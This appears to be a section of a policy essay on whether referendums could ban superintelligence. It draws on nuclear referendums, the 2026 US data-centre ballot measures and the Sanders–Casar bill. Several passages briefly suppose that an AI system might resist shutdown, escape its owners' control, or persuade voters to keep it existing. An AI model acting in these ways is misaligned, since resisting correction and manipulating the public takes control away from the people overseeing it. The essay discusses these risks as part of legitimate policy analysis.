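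An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argued that an international ban on superintelligence is enforceable because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, requires a large and traceable industrial process. A reader objected that the most dangerous systems may not need the biggest facilities. The reader may well be right in the long run, since developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips. A ban enforced through data centres would therefore become harder to maintain over time.

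Voters can decide about software even when it isn't tied to a place. In 2021 the Swiss rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identities, and in 2025 they narrowly accepted a state-run version. A question about superintelligence could also be put on a ballot, but the result would be difficult to enforce.

### Can a finished system stay switched off?

The finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf sat unused for seven years while politicians argued about it, and it endangered nobody. A finished AI system is harder to leave unused safely, because its owner could use it privately, a thief could copy it, and the system itself might resist being shut down.

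Genetic engineering is a closer comparison, because nobody can recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops still allowed field trials, which partly answers Ball's objection that a ban on superintelligence would leave research to a single licensed group. A law can permit research by anyone who meets its conditions. But fencing off a trial field is much better understood than containing a system more intelligent than the people guarding it.

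People voting on nuclear power could also look at reactors and accidents in other countries, while no superintelligence exists yet to inspect. A vote held before one exists would be less well informed. But if such a system can escape its owners' control, a vote held afterwards might come too late to refuse it.

### What if other countries carry on?

Austria's refusal spared Austrians the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf, though not the danger from Temelín. A country that refused superintelligence might gain much less, because everyone might suffer equally if another country lost control of such a system.

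Ball thought the United States would lose a lot if it slowed down while others did not. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Tegmark called this a "suicide race" and argued that China's leaders would never let a company build something that could overthrow them. His evidence was partly second-hand, from a conversation in which Elon Musk described warning Chinese officials in 2023. His reasoning is plausible, but it depends on the leaders recognising the danger in time and not trusting their own engineers to control the system.

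National referendums are poorly suited to deciding whether superintelligence should be built. A refusal would matter most in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The United States has no national referendum, and a Chinese vote would measure public opinion no better than Kazakhstan's nuclear referendum did. A Swiss or Austrian ban could stop local development and influence other governments, but stopping development elsewhere would require treaties.

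### Could development outrun a campaign?

After the Chernobyl accident, it took more than four years for nuclear initiatives to reach Swiss voters. In the debate, Tegmark mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of superintelligence within a thousand days, which is less than three years. Ball guessed that a system better than anyone at law and coding would exist by about 2030, but he expected safety standards for AI to develop gradually over the next decade or longer.

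Votes can happen much faster when parliament calls them. Austria's lower house passed the Zwentendorf law about four months before the referendum, and Taiwan's parliament adopted its question in mid-August 2026, 15 weeks before the November vote. Speed also matters less if the law pauses development until the vote, because companies then have a reason to hurry it. Without a pause, a campaign for a ban could collect all its signatures and still be too late to prevent development.

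### The American votes on data centres

The closest thing so far to a popular vote on AI came on 3 November 2026, when towns and counties across the United States voted on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures in ten states, of which the side favouring restrictions won 46, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted fewer measures but named the same single exception.

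In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn the council's decisions to open 546 acres to data centres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that residents of ten other Ohio towns and villages amended their local charters, the equivalent of constitutions, to restrict the largest data centres. Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, removed a mayor and two commissioners who had supported a $1 billion Meta project.

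Lundry grouped the measures by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on allowing data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
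| Financial conditions for large projects | 1 | 87% |

The planning rules are especially relevant to the Statement on Superintelligence because one of them, in Grove City, Ohio, would make large developments depend on a public vote. It passed with only 55 per cent. The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 per cent of 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. People seem much more willing to refuse a data centre than to give themselves the right to decide on future projects. But there were only five such measures, and Grove City voters may have worried about delaying ordinary building projects.

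### Did people vote on AI or on their electricity bills?

Lundry argues that voters were judging the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it they could vote against. In a national survey he cites, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15 per cent harm from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. The survey isn't neutral evidence, because OpenAI paid for it and would presumably prefer people to be worrying about bills. But *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentioned energy bills and land use, along with AI's effect on the economy.

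The best evidence on this point is a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. In the country as a whole, 40 per cent supported data centres and 40 per cent opposed them. But 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey, and 65 per cent in their own town. So at least a quarter of those polled opposed a local data centre but not data centres in general. They may be happy to use AI that runs somewhere else, much as Austrians buy electricity from countries with nuclear reactors.

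Opposition also crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans who voted didn't want a data centre in their area, even though they mostly supported Republican candidates. The issue's effect on votes for candidates is less clear. In one half of the OpenAI-funded survey, 57 per cent said candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them "a lot" or "some". In the other half, people could first say these positions had made no difference, and only 33 per cent reported any influence.

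These votes were mainly about electricity, water and land, but they could still affect AI a great deal. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45 per cent of the country's planned capacity. California's nuclear ban kept out new reactors even though its legal basis was economic. Local rules about power and water may likewise slow AI more effectively than laws about AI, or developers may simply build data centres where fewer people object.

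Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in Congress, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Some politicians are already trying to connect the two issues. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

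### Who would decide under the current proposals?

In September 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed a direct ban on superintelligence. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek one. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) pointed out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

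Announcing the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the bill, as its sponsors summarize it, doesn't provide for a popular vote. Congress would impose the ban, experts would advise the new department, and diplomats would seek agreements with other countries. The ban would also be permanent, whereas the Statement's prohibition would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. A later Congress could repeal the ban, so Americans would have the same influence over it through elections that Germans had over nuclear power.

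The bill's definition is also broader than the Statement's. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Statement refers only to systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything. If Brockman was right about Astra, the bill might outlaw a product that people already use. Ball predicted this problem, and a referendum on the same text would confuse voters as well as lawyers.

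AI companies have suggested giving the public a say. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he wanted much of the world to be able to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes this and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The companies have consulted the public on a smaller scale, about how AI should behave but not about whether to build it. In 2023 OpenAI funded experiments in public consultation, and Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a chatbot.

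Some American towns have gone further with data centres. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require their approval for tax incentives for such projects, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state policy. An initiative in nearby Janesville would require a referendum on any project costing more than $450 million at a former car factory. If voters rejected one plan, the next would need a new referendum (Ballotpedia, 2026). Montana once had the same rule for nuclear plants, though Janesville's would apply to only one site.

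A similar vote on superintelligence is possible in principle. Swiss citizens could propose a constitutional ban, and citizens in many American states could put a law on the ballot, though federal law could override it. The global citizens' assembly that Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed would not be limited to one country, but governments would not have to follow its recommendations.

### Could AI win its own referendum?

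Companies have long campaigned for their own products, as utilities did in California in 1976 and drug companies did in Switzerland in 1998. An AI company could also use the technology on the ballot to persuade voters, which would be new.

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Also that year, Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot could change people's opinions of election candidates and, in Massachusetts, of a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. The participants had agreed to these conversations, and ordinary voters might end them. But many people already ask chatbots for information, so a biased answer could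 reach them without looking like campaigning.

The AI industry's political spending has had little success so far. Ruddock reports that a network of political groups funded partly by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent millions on the 2026 elections with little effect. Opponents can also use AI to write their arguments. The danger would be greater if one side had a much better system, or if the companies running the most popular chatbots all wanted the same result.

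Persuasion is a further reason to hold any vote before superintelligence exists. A system that outperformed all humans at essentially every cognitive task would also be better at persuading people. If it could influence the public, its owners could use it to win a later vote on whether to keep it, or the system could win the vote itself if they had lost control of it. Nuclear reactors can't persuade anyone, so Swiss and Taiwanese voters have been able to change their minds about them.
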